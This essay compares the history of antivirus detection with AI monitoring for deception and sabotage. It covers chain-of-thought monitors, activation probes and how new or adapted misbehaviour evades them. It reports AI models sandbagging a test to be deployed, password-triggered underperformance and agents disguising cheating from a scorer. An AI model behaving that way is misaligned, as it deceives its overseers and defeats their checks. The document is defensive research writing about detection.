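# Lessons from antivirus history for detecting new kinds of AI misbehaviour

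## What antivirus programs and AI monitors try to detect

Antivirus software searches computers for malware, which is software written to do harm. Companies have sold antivirus software since the late 1980s, and they have built it mainly from malware that someone has already found. An analyst takes the harmful program apart, and the company adds a way of recognising it to the product. AI developers now run monitors, which score a model's behaviour for signs of deception or sabotage. They build these monitors in a similar way, largely from examples that researchers have found or staged on purpose.

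In both fields, it therefore matters whether a detector built from known examples can catch misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), a handbook for the US standards agency NIST, says that antivirus software looks for characteristics of known malware, which works very well on known malware, but that it "does not excel at stopping previously unknown threats". By 2013, attackers could buy toolkits that let them tailor a program to each victim, so antivirus software could easily encounter a program that no analyst had examined.

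UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran into the same limit with a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests of AI models. Staff checked the monitor against examples of cheating they had identified by hand, so the check could only cover cheating that a person had already recognised. They described their counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances.

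### What an antivirus program examines

Souppaya and Scarfone define malware broadly as any program that someone covertly inserts into another with the intent to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise compromise the victim's systems. Its forms include viruses, which copy themselves into other programs or files; worms, which spread from machine to machine on their own; and Trojan horses, which look harmless but have a hidden purpose.

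The easiest evidence to check is the file itself. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how early antivirus products did this. An analyst looked for a sequence of bytes, called a signature, that was unique to one virus and present in every copy of it. The product then searched each program on the computer for that signature. This kind of scanner can check a file without running it or needing a new analysis of what it does.

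Some malicious code can't be recognized from a program's bytes until the program runs. To detect it, an antivirus product can run the suspect program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The products Nachenberg described simulated a whole computer in software, ran the program there, and searched the simulated memory for signatures as the hidden code unpacked itself.

The remaining evidence is what programs do on the computers people actually use. Recording and judging this behaviour is called endpoint monitoring. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend scanning each file when a user downloads, opens or runs it, and monitoring the mail clients, browsers and messaging software through which infections tend to arrive. Related products monitor attempts to change files, which can expose a virus that has no signature yet. This evidence is the most realistic, but it comes late,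 because the program is already running where it can do harm.

### What an AI monitor examines

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines an AI system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. This definition covers many harmless mistakes. The primer separates ordinary errors, such as accidentally giving false information, from cases in which a model conceals something or does damage to advance an objective. Monitors for deception and sabotage target the second group, and most of the alarming examples in it come from staged tests.

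*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as any trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. Its access determines what it can read. A model's outputs (its answers to the user) are the easiest to get. A model working as an agent also takes actions, such as running commands or editing files. An action-only monitor reads only the outputs and actions. It is often itself a language model, and in the paper's experiments it gave each step of an agent's work a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

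A reasoning monitor also reads the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. This can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. But the monitor depends on the model continuing to write down its reasoning in a form that people can follow and that reflects what it goes on to do. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider that dependence fragile, so they concentrated on monitors that don't need the chain of thought.

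A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, rather than on the text itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a falsehood, and trained probes to distinguish the two halves using only the activations. To use a probe while an agent was working, they paused the agent after each action and inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the agent's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They treated the step as suspicious if the probe's score indicated a lie much more strongly for "No" than for "Yes".

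These probes have a narrow target. The researchers trained them on statements that the model believes to be false. In nearly all the training data, they could establish this belief from the transcript or from common knowledge, for instance when the model contradicted an earlier tool result. This target does not include misleading statements that are true, or deceptive intent as such.

Antivirus programs and AI monitors check for problems at fairly similar stages. Running a program in a sandbox resembles testing a model before release, and endpoint monitoring resembles monitoring a model in use. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws the same division for AI and adds a third stage, investigating incidents afterwards. Scanning a file's bytes has no good counterpart in AI. A trained model is also a file, but developers do not write its behaviour line by line, and nobody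 can yet tell from the stored numbers what the model will do. Probes come closest, but they need the model to be running.

### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a tester has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are bad and 900 harmless, and an invented detector sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 45 | 855 | 900 |

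Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Precision would be lower if fewer than one in ten cases were bad.

Most detectors produce a score, and a person decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

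The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Each of the 80 flagged bad cases must have scored above each of the 855 unflagged harmless ones, which makes 68,400 pairs in the right order. The 20 missed bad cases must have scored below the 45 false alarms, which makes 900 pairs in the wrong order. We can't tell the order of the other 20,700 from the table. So this detector's AUROC could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99, and someone who knows only the AUROC can't calculate the recall at a given threshold.

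Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. One model is telling the truth and the other is lying, and the researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Their strongest type of probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold fixed on other data, it had a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 3%. They also used a set of 14 simulated office and computing scenarios in which some agents pursue a hidden side task. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on this set, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that saw only the agents' actions.

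All of these measures are averages over whatever bad cases the tester collected. If ten of the 100 bad cases in the table were of one unusual kind and the detector missed them all, its recall could still be 90%. If the tester had not thought to include that kind, recall would not reflect the detector's failure to catch it.

### New variants, new types and adapted behaviour

A new variant is a known kind of misbehaviour in a new form. Nachenberg's example is the encrypted virus, which scrambles its own code with a different key each time it infects a program. In his illustration, a simple letter shift turns the word VIRUS into WJSVT under one key and XKTWU under the next. A scanner that searches for the original bytes finds neither, although the virus still does what it did before. Similarly, an AI agent that skipped its tests might tell the same lie in different words, reporting "all tests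 pass" on one day and "the suite ran clean" on another. To keep their probes from relying on one phrasing, Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the questions and replies in their training data, sometimes having another model write new ones.

A new type of misbehaviour is one that is absent from the examples used to build the detector. Until the mid-1990s, scanners searched programs and the start-up areas of disks, because that was where viruses were found. Virus writers then began using macros, the small programs that a word processor stores inside a document. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* (September 1995) reported on one of the first macro viruses, Winword.concept. The industry was so unprepared that Microsoft itself was distributing the virus on a CD-ROM for hardware makers. One expert told the paper that the virus was "a completely new infection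 mechanism". Better signatures for program files would not have helped, because scanners did not look inside documents. Learning to do so was slow. Virus Bulletin's *In the Beginning was the Word* (1996) compared a Word document to an entire filing system, whose undocumented format researchers had to reverse-engineer before they could find the macros.

People can evidently foresee a type of attack without having a detector for it. Macro viruses were new in the sense that scanners didn't cover them, but people had thought of them long before. O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, a chapter from a handbook on malicious code, notes that researchers had discussed such viruses in the 1980s and were puzzled that none had taken off. According to Virus Bulletin, the arrival of an Excel virus still shocked many researchers, even though it was the obvious next step after Word viruses.

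Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is a comparable case for AI. In an experiment that CSIS describes, a model taking a chemistry test found a note indicating that it would not be deployed if it scored too high, and it reasoned that it should get only some of the answers right. A probe trained only on factual lies may not respond to sandbagging, since a model can hide an ability without making any claim about itself.

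In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran roughly this test on deception probes. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team's deception probes correctly flagged one of them on many of the test tasks, and did better than reading transcripts. But the probes also raised false alarms on harmless models that the first team had given odd habits, such as piling up double negatives. Using all its methods except retraining the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It is hard to attribute this result to novelty alone, because the first team had designed its models to confuse the second. Still, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites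 work by Natarajan and colleagues for the view that probes carry over poorly from one type of deception to another. Hollinsworth and colleagues take the same work as a reason to train on a much wider range of examples.

Adapted behaviour is misbehaviour shaped by what the detector catches. Malware authors routinely adapted their programs in this way. *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes criminals who disguised their malware, tested it against antivirus products using AVCheck, and released it only once it went undetected. An international police operation took AVCheck offline in May 2025 (CyberScoop, 2025). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 disguised cheating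 that they expected an automatic scorer to catch.

Adaptation can happen without anyone planning it. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention numerous incidents in which developers' training accidentally put pressure on models' written reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, a model may come to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it then does. Whether or not the adaptation is planned, recall measured beforehand is a poor guide to how well the detector works afterwards, and adaptation can happen again after every repair.

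One case can belong to more than one of these kinds of novelty. The underperforming models in the auditing game were probably a new type for the deception probes, and their makers had also adapted them to the other team's likely methods. The distinction still matters because success against one kind of novelty is weak evidence of success against the others. For example, a detector that recognises every rewording of a lie may never have been trained or tested on sandbagging.

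### Malware is written to harm

Many fields try to detect things that are rare and hidden, but malware detection is an especially apt comparison for AI monitoring because a malicious program, like an AI agent, can respond to being examined. This similarity is central to the argument in *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) that the evaluation of AI agents is repeating the history of malware analysis. The paper also points out that, in both fields, a single action seldom shows whether behaviour is malicious. A program that schedules a task for later may be trying to stay on the machine or doing ordinary automation, and an upload to a cloud folder may be theft or a backup. An agent's change to a configuration file is similarly ambiguous.

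The first difference, which Aonzo and colleagues also name, is intent. People write malware to cause harm, but they deploy agents to do useful work, and most of the time the agents do it. A verdict on an agent therefore covers only one stretch of its conduct, whereas every copy of an identified virus is bad and the antivirus product can delete or quarantine it. In their tests of hidden side tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to mark the step at which each run turned to the side task, and they counted everything the agent had done before that step as harmless.

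Viruses sometimes infect useful programs, and an antivirus product can often remove the virus and restore the original file because the virus is a separate piece of code. AI developers lack this remedy. The same trained network produces both an agent's honest work and its sabotage, and no one yet knows how to remove the sabotage and be sure of keeping the honest work.

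## Signature matching and the polymorphic virus

Signature matching is the oldest method in antivirus software, and at first it worked well because every copy of a virus was the same. From the late 1980s, virus writers found ways to make the copies differ, and antivirus makers looked for whatever stayed the same.

### Choosing a signature and searching for it

*Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, an IBM patent by Kephart, describes the analyst's part of the work. The analyst converts the virus's machine code into readable instructions and discards the parts that probably differ from one copy to the next. From the rest, the analyst picks a stretch of instructions that seems unlikely to occur in an ordinary program. The bytes that encode it, typically 12 to 36 of them, become the signature. To find the parts that vary, Kephart suggests running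 the virus on an isolated machine, letting it infect decoy programs, and comparing the copies. Instructions make better signatures than data such as text messages, which a virus or a person modifying it can easily change.

The first scanners read each program from beginning to end, looking for every signature they had. According to Nachenberg, this became very slow once there were hundreds of signatures. But most viruses were less than 4 kilobytes long and sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so a scanner could skip the middle and search less than 8 kilobytes.

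Entry-point scanning narrowed the search further. A program's entry point is the location of the first instruction the computer executes. Almost all viruses that infected files either placed themselves there or inserted a jump to their own code, so they would run whenever the user started the program. The scanner therefore starts at the entry point, follows any jumps until it reaches an instruction that is not a jump, and searches for signatures there.

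Nachenberg illustrates this with a list of steps for sending a fax. In the infected list, line 1 has become "Skip to step 6", and the virus's instructions begin on line 6. The scanner starts at line 1, moves to line 6 and searches there, without reading the lines about dialling and pressing SEND.

This shortcut relied on a habit that some virus writers later dropped. *Hunting For Metamorphic*, by the Symantec researchers Ször and Ferrie, describes Zmist, a virus that leaves the entry point alone and inserts itself among the program's existing instructions. As a result, the virus sometimes never runs.

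### Why signatures rarely raise false alarms

A long, exact sequence of bytes seldom occurs twice by chance. If programs were random bytes, a 16-byte signature would match at any given position with a probability of about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. Real programs are much more repetitive, because programmers reuse the same libraries and their tools produce the same sequences of instructions. Kephart therefore estimates the risk of a false alarm by counting how often short pieces of the signature occur in a large collection of ordinary programs.

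*Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, by Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, describes Hancock, a later system of this kind at Symantec. Hancock estimates how likely a 48-byte sequence is to appear in harmless software by multiplying 48 probabilities, one for each byte given the four bytes before it. If those four bytes are rare in the collection of harmless software, Hancock relies more on shorter contexts. If they occur 32 times, it gives equal weight to the estimates from the four-byte context and from shorter ones. Symantec required its signatures to have a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

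The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the quality of the collection of harmless programs. IBM had used a similar method successfully, but it produced many false alarms after Symantec acquired it. Symantec's engineers thought the customers explained the difference. IBM sold mainly to companies, whose software was easier to collect, while home users ran a much wider range of programs.

Hancock also rejects a sequence if the malware files that contain it are too dissimilar, because a sequence shared by many kinds of malware probably comes from a library that harmless programs use too. The analyst has the same reason to choose a sequence found only in one virus or one family of viruses. Choosing such a specific sequence prevents false alarms, but it also means the signature can't detect an unrelated virus.

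A signature can catch a new variant if the variant keeps the bytes that the signature matches. Partly for this reason, Griffin and colleagues wanted signatures that each covered many members of a malware family. But most signatures then in use were hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a whole file, and each typically covered a single sample. Symantec saw more than a million distinct samples in 2008, more than in all previous years combined.

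### Encrypted viruses and mutation engines

*Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) identifies Cascade, from 1988, as the first virus to encrypt its own code. An encrypted virus cannot run while its code is scrambled, so it carries a short decryption routine that unscrambles the rest, called the virus body. The encryption key changed with each infection, so the body looked different each time. The decryption routine stayed the same, so antivirus makers took their signatures from it.

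Most of these routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, Nachenberg writes, which was usually enough for a signature. But with shorter signatures, a scanner was more likely to flag a clean program or misidentify the virus in an infected one. Antivirus makers therefore added a second check, known as x-raying. When the scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried to decrypt what followed, assuming the virus used one of a few simple encryption methods. Many viruses did, so the check often showed whether a program was infected and with which virus.

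Polymorphic viruses, which Beaucamps dates to 1990, also did away with the fixed decryption routine. Each one carries a mutation engine, a program that writes a new routine for every infection. All the routines do the same job, but they may have hardly any bytes in common. Some engines could produce billions of billions of billions of routines. The engine is in the encrypted part of the virus, so a scanner cannot search for it either.

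In 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger gave away an engine with instructions, so other virus writers did not have to build their own. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, a 1996 white paper that Nachenberg also wrote, reports that researchers had identified 50 engines by then. The problem was still small in practice, because polymorphic viruses made up about 5% of the 8,000 known viruses and only 20 of them were in circulation.

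Antivirus makers first responded by writing a separate program for each polymorphic virus to detect the kinds of instructions its engine produced. Each program could take days or months to write, and the extra programs slowed the scanner. They were also prone to false alarms, because the more complex engines produced routines that were hard to distinguish from legitimate code.

Scanners also missed infections. In tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev, most scanners missed some files infected using Dark Avenger's engine, occasionally as many as 10%. Ször and Ferrie point out that undetected infections can accumulate until every file on a machine has one. Suppose the scanner misses one form of the virus in ten, and each time the user restores the flagged files from a backup, the virus reinfects them in new forms. About 65% of the files would carry an undetected infection after ten rounds,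 and about 90% after 22.

### Generic decryption

With generic decryption, scanners no longer had to recognise the decryption routine. Beaucamps credits Eugene Kaspersky with working out the technique in 1992, and Nachenberg reports that several companies adopted it in the two years before his 1997 article. A mutation engine can write the routine in many ways, but every version has to restore the same virus body, because the body is the code that infects other programs. The body is therefore an invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the virus's appearance changes.

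A generic decryption scanner has three parts. The emulator simulates a computer in which the suspect program runs. The signature scanner searches the simulated memory. The control module sets how long the program runs.

The emulator begins at the program's entry point. If a polymorphic virus has infected the program, its decryption routine starts to run and writes the unscrambled body into simulated memory. The scanner tracks which parts of memory the program has changed and regularly searches them for the signatures of known virus bodies. Because the virus does the decryption itself, the scanner doesn't have to be programmed with the encryption method. Once the body is visible, the scanner can also identify the exact virus. False alarms become less likely because the scanner is matching the fixed body rather than the variable decryption routine.

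Generic decryption greatly reduced the work for analysts, who could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours. But they still needed a copy of the virus first. A virus with an unfamiliar body would decrypt itself in the emulator and match no signature, so the technique recognised new variants only of viruses that analysts had already studied.

The control module, which decides when to stop emulating a program, was the hardest part to design. Most programs are clean, so they never produce the match that would end the search. Nachenberg estimates that running each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but make the scanner too slow to use. If the emulator stopped after 15 instructions, it could miss a virus whose routine began with instructions that did nothing. Nachenberg compares choosing when to stop to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved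 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop.

Antivirus makers used heuristics to decide when to stop checking a program. In an example from the Symantec white paper, the control module starts with a 10% probability that the program is infected. It adjusts this figure as the program runs and stops when the figure reaches zero.

| What the program does in the emulator | Change in percentage points |
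|---|---|
| Overwrites a stored value before using it | +1.2 |
| Executes an instruction that does nothing | +0.5 |
| Writes nothing to memory in 100 instructions | −5 |
| Calls on the DOS operating system | −15 |

If an ordinary program calls DOS early, the figure drops below zero and emulation ends. A program that keeps doing pointless calculations is emulated for longer. But rules like these needed constant adjustment. According to the white paper, if researchers changed rules that detected 500 viruses in order to catch five new ones, the rules might then miss ten of the original 500.

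Symantec's own product, Striker, replaced the general rules with a profile of each known polymorphic virus and mutation engine. It kept running a program only while the program's behaviour fitted at least one profile. This was faster, and researchers could add a profile without affecting the others. But the decision to stop now depended on known examples. If a known virus acquired an unfamiliar engine, Striker could stop the program before the virus decrypted its body, even though Striker had a signature for that body.

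Virus writers took advantage of the limits on emulation. The virus Win95/Bistro can repeat do-nothing code millions of times before it starts its real work. Other viruses spread only on certain days. The Symantec white paper also describes a hypothetical virus inside a program that waits for the user to press a key, which would never happen in the emulator. Beaucamps observes that a scanner, unlike an attacker, has to leave the user enough computing power to work.

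### How metamorphic viruses removed the invariant

A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body each time it spreads. Early examples made fairly simple changes. Ször and Ferrie describe Win95/Regswap, from December 1998, which kept the same instructions but changed which of the processor's registers (small storage slots) they used. A signature with wildcards (positions where any byte counts as a match) could still find it. Win32/Ghost shuffled its ten subroutines, which gave 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but a scanner could still search for the contents of the subroutines.

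Win95/Zperm, from 2000, was harder to detect. It inserted jumps and useless instructions throughout its code, and sometimes replaced an instruction with an equivalent one. For example, a program can set a register to zero by subtracting it from itself or by exclusive-ORing it with itself, which has the same effect but uses different bytes. Zperm also never assembled a constant body in memory, so an emulator could not wait for the body to be unscrambled and then search it, as it can with an ordinary polymorphic virus.

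Some features of these viruses remained constant, but they were more abstract than a sequence of bytes. The virus W95/Puron always executed the same core instructions in the same order, with junk in between. A scanner could separate the code into instructions, ignore the junk and check the order. To detect the ACG virus, a scanner also needed an emulator. When ACG made a particular call to the operating system, two registers held values that were the same throughout one class of ACG viruses.

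These methods needed careful analysis of each virus, and shortcuts caused false alarms. For instance, the encrypted form of Zmist increases the stated size of one section of a program by at least 32 kilobytes without increasing the space that section takes up on disk. A scanner can look for this discrepancy, but programs compressed to save space have it too.

Few viruses used such advanced methods. Beaucamps wrote in 2007 that those that did were often buggy and easy to stop. Criminals found a simpler way to make malware look new. Krebs on Security (2014), a security news site, describes "crypting" services that scan a customer's malware with all the antivirus products on the market, scramble it, and repeat the process until none detects it. The services do this on their own machines, so the malware doesn't have to contain a mutation engine that analysts could study.

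### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Long before metamorphic viruses, Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly identify every virus. He gave the proof in Cohen (1984), *Cure of Computer Viruses*, and in a journal article, Cohen (1987), *Computer Viruses*. He defined a virus as any program that can insert copies of itself, possibly altered, into other programs.

Suppose a perfect detector, D, could correctly determine whether any program is a virus. Someone could then write a program, C, that runs D on C itself and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D classifies C as a virus, C infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies C as harmless, C infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect detector can exist.

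Cohen uses the same kind of contradiction to show that no program can always tell whether two altered versions of a virus are equivalent. Reliably detecting polymorphic viruses can take an impractical amount of computation even when their length is limited. Beaucamps cites a proof that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Cohen notes that, despite his result, any particular virus can be detected by some method. His example is a virus that marks infected files with the number 1234567, which a scanner can easily look for. The virus writer can then change the mark to 123456, and the defender has to change the scanner. Evans adds in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the proof only requires a detector to be wrong about some programs, so the detector could still be right about nearly all of them. In practice, antivirus companies accept some missed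 viruses to avoid annoying customers with false alarms.

Cohen argues that watching a program's behaviour does not avoid the problem. A compiler, for example, may spread a virus only when it receives certain inputs, so a detector would have to recognise those inputs in advance. Evans considers a system that watches a program as it runs and blocks harmful actions. He sees no theoretical reason why such a system couldn't be perfect, but thinks it would be hard to define harmful actions in a way that doesn't include useful ones. His view is compatible with Cohen's argument, which is about predicting what a program will do rather than intervening as it runs.

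The same distinction applies to AI. Cohen's contradiction works because C can respond to D's verdict. If a monitor judges an action that an agent has already taken, the agent can't change the action to make the verdict wrong. But an agent that learns it was predicted to behave well after release could then misbehave. In both cases the monitor can make ordinary mistakes, which are likely to be a much bigger problem than Cohen's contradiction.

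### How much antivirus software caught

Cohen's proof doesn't show how often real products fail. The best-known estimate comes from Brian Dye, then a senior vice president at Symantec. Hackett (2014), in *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)*, reports his estimate that traditional methods caught more than 45% of threats, which PBS reported as about 55% of attacks getting through. Dye told The Wall Street Journal in May 2014 that antivirus software "is dead", but explained in a follow-up interview that he had meant it was not enough on its own.

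This was a company executive's estimate, and neither report explains what counted as a threat or how Symantec measured it. Symantec also had commercial interests on both sides of the question, since antivirus products still brought in more than 40% of its revenue while it was launching new services to help businesses detect and respond to break-ins.

Other figures from the time vary widely. PBS also mentions a report by the security company RedSocks, which found that antivirus software missed more than 25% of malicious files in the first three months of 2014. The New York Times said that hackers had installed 45 pieces of malware on its network over three months and that Symantec's software had caught one, according to ABC News' *Symantec Responds to New York Times China Hack Report* (2013).

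So recall ranged from 2% to 75%, depending on whose malware was counted. The New York Times case was a single break-in by people who wanted to stay hidden, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary user could expect. None of the figures separates new variants from new types of malware. They also can't show how well signatures alone worked, because antivirus products by then used heuristics too. Krebs on Security was highly critical of antivirus software but noted that it very often recognised a new variant as similar to an earlier threat.

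### What could play the part of a signature in AI monitoring

The closest thing to a signature in AI monitoring is a keyword rule. A developer could flag every command that edits a test file, or every chain of thought that contains a phrase from an earlier case of cheating. Rules like these take little compute and are easy to check. A looser version gives a language model a list of known tricks to look for. The model can recognise a trick in different words, which a byte signature can't do, but people still have to notice a trick before they can list it.

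Keyword rules are also much more likely than byte signatures to raise false alarms. An analyst can usually find a sequence of bytes that almost never occurs in harmless programs, but honest agents write phrases like "skip this test" and "bypass the cache" all the time. Flagging access to something an honest agent has no reason to touch, such as a file of test answers, may work better. Hackett describes a similar approach in network security, where Juniper Networks planted false information in a network and flagged anyone who touched it, regardless of how they got there.

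Another difficulty is that misbehaviour by AI agents doesn't spread as exact copies. An antivirus company could analyse one virus and protect every customer from identical copies of it. Two runs of the same AI agent will rarely produce the same transcript, even if the agent cheats in both. Because the same trained model produced both runs, they may share a tendency to cheat, but a detection rule has to be fairly general to catch it.

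Finding an invariant, as generic decryption did, would be more useful. One candidate is the harm itself. An agent that sabotages software has to make it worse in some way, whatever the agent writes in its reasoning. A monitor could compare the files before and after, or run the original tests on the new code, without knowing in advance how the agent had done the damage.

This approach has some of the same problems as the emulator. The harm may occur after monitoring ends or somewhere the monitor doesn't cover, and developers have to decide how much checking is practical. They also have to define harm, a difficulty Evans raises about malware. Sandbagging is especially difficult because nothing gets damaged, and the tester doesn't know what score the model could have achieved.

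Another candidate is the model's belief that its statement is false. A liar can phrase a lie in many ways, but this belief is present every time. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to detect signs of it in the model's activations. If models represent such beliefs consistently, a probe could work regardless of how a lie is worded, much as generic decryption worked regardless of how a virus's decryption routine was written.

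But antivirus makers had a stronger reason to rely on their invariant. A processor can't execute encrypted instructions, so an encrypted virus has to decrypt its code before running it. Nobody has shown that a neural network has to represent falsehood the same way for every kind of lie. Researchers can only test how well a given probe works on other kinds of lie.

An agent that changes its plan is even less like a polymorphic virus. A mutation engine produces different forms of one fixed program, and the number of forms may be small. Win95/Memorial, for example, could build 96 decryption patterns. Some antivirus products still did not detect every one, but an analyst who took the engine apart could work out the full range and use the virus to generate as many test copies as needed.

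An AI agent can misbehave in a quite different way each time. An agent asked to fix a program that is failing its tests could cheat by altering the tests, by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or by claiming that the tests passed without having run them. These methods need not share a single step, so a rule that catches one may miss the others. Developers can run the agent many times to collect more examples, but they have no mutation engine to take apart to find out when the list is complete.

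## How learned malware detectors perform on newer malware

Antivirus companies added heuristics to catch malware that no analyst had seen. These rules flag traits common in malware, so they don't need to match a known sample. Researchers then built programs that learn such rules from examples. Most AI monitors also depend on learning from examples, so the performance of these detectors on malware newer than their training data is relevant to AI monitoring.

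### From hand-written rules to learned ones

The IBM patent *Adaptive statistical regression and classification of data strings* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues) describes how experts built heuristics by hand. They chose traits that many viruses had, or might have, and designed a formula that turned the frequencies of these traits into a verdict.

In an invented example, a scanner gives a program 3 points for jumping to the end of its own file as soon as it starts, 2 for searching for other programs, and 4 for opening one to change it. The scanner raises an alarm at 6 points. A virus that does all three scores 9, even if no analyst has seen it before. But an installer that finds old programs and replaces them scores 6, so the scanner flags it too.

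The IBM researchers saw two problems with this approach. There were already thousands of viruses, so listing all the telltale traits by hand was very hard. Even with a good list, it was hard to decide how much each trait should count.

A classifier can learn this from examples labelled as malicious or harmless. IBM used a simple neural network, which multiplies the count for each trait by a number called a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes on the labelled examples.

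### IBM's boot-sector network

IBM applied this method to boot viruses, which infect the boot sector, the small piece of code a computer loads from a disk when it starts. *Neural networks for computer virus recognition* (Tesauro, Kephart and Sorkin, 1996) reports that boot viruses were only about 5% of known viruses but caused nearly 90% of incidents. They were also a fairly manageable target, because a boot sector is typically 512 bytes long.

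The traits were three-byte sequences, which the researchers selected automatically. They listed the sequences in the viral training examples and discarded any that also appeared in the legitimate examples. This could leave tens of thousands, so they chose a small set that included at least four sequences from every virus in the training data. The network in the patent used 51 inputs.

None of the chosen sequences appeared in any legitimate training example, so the network could get a perfect training score by flagging everything that contained even one. But a new, harmless boot sector might contain one by chance and be wrongly flagged. The researchers therefore took 512-byte pieces of ordinary programs, kept those that contained some of the sequences, and used them as extra harmless examples. They trained the network on 105 viral boot sectors, 45 legitimate ones and 97 of these pieces.

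In the patent's test, the network caught 58 of 64 viruses that it had not trained on and made no mistakes on 20 legitimate boot sectors. Twenty is too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate boot sectors would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

*Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (Schultz, Eskin and colleagues, 2001) reports that the network detected 80–85% of unknown boot viruses, with a false-positive rate below 1%. IBM distributed the network to millions of users as part of its antivirus product.

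The patent suggested that similar techniques could detect viruses that infect files. But Schultz and colleagues report that IBM's researchers found no way to apply the network to the other 95% of malware, and that a later attempt on Windows programs was less accurate. This may be partly because boot sectors are all short and do much the same job, while ordinary programs vary widely in size and purpose.

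### The Columbia experiment

Schultz and colleagues tried to cover a wider range of malware. They collected 3,265 malicious programs and 1,001 harmless ones. They extracted three types of features without running the programs: the Windows functions that a program uses, the readable text inside it, and its byte sequences. They could extract the Windows functions only from the 244 programs that were in a suitable format.

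The researchers used naive Bayes classifiers for the text and bytes, which combine the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. In one illustration, the word "windows" appeared almost entirely in harmless programs, while "\*.COM", a search pattern for program files, appeared almost entirely in malicious ones. The byte-sequence data did not fit in memory, so the researchers divided it among six classifiers and combined their results.

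They compared these methods with signatures they generated automatically from the same training programs. The results for malware outside the training set were as follows.

| Method | Features | Malware detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Byte sequences | 33.75% | 0% |
| Learned rules | Windows functions | 71.05% | 7.77% |
| Naive Bayes | Text | 97.43% | 3.80% |
| Six naive Bayes classifiers | Byte sequences | 97.76% | 6.01% |

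The best classifier detected nearly three times as much malware as the signatures did, but it wrongly flagged about one harmless program in 17. With a stricter threshold, the false-positive rate fell to 0.39% and the detection rate fell to 65.62%, which was still almost twice the rate for signatures.

The labels came from McAfee's commercial virus scanner, so any malicious program the scanner missed counted as harmless. The malware was therefore new to the classifier but not to the antivirus industry. The experiment measured how well the classifier could reproduce the scanner's labels, and could not show whether it would catch malware that the scanner missed.

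The researchers also split the programs at random, training on four fifths and testing on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every program had been in a test set. A classifier could therefore train on a later version of a virus and then get credit for detecting an earlier one. A third of the "unseen" malware matched signatures generated from other samples, which suggests that many of the programs were closely related.

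Kolter and Maloof (2006), in *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild*, tested their classifiers on 291 malicious programs discovered after they had assembled their original collection. The best classifier detected 98% of them at a threshold intended to give a 5% false-positive rate. This early result was encouraging, but 291 programs found soon after the training data was collected are a weak test of how long a classifier stays useful.

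### Time-ordered testing

Malware and harmless programs both change over time, so the new files a classifier has to judge gradually become less like the ones it trained on. Researchers call this drift. Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets hides the effect of drift because the training set then includes examples from every period in the test set.

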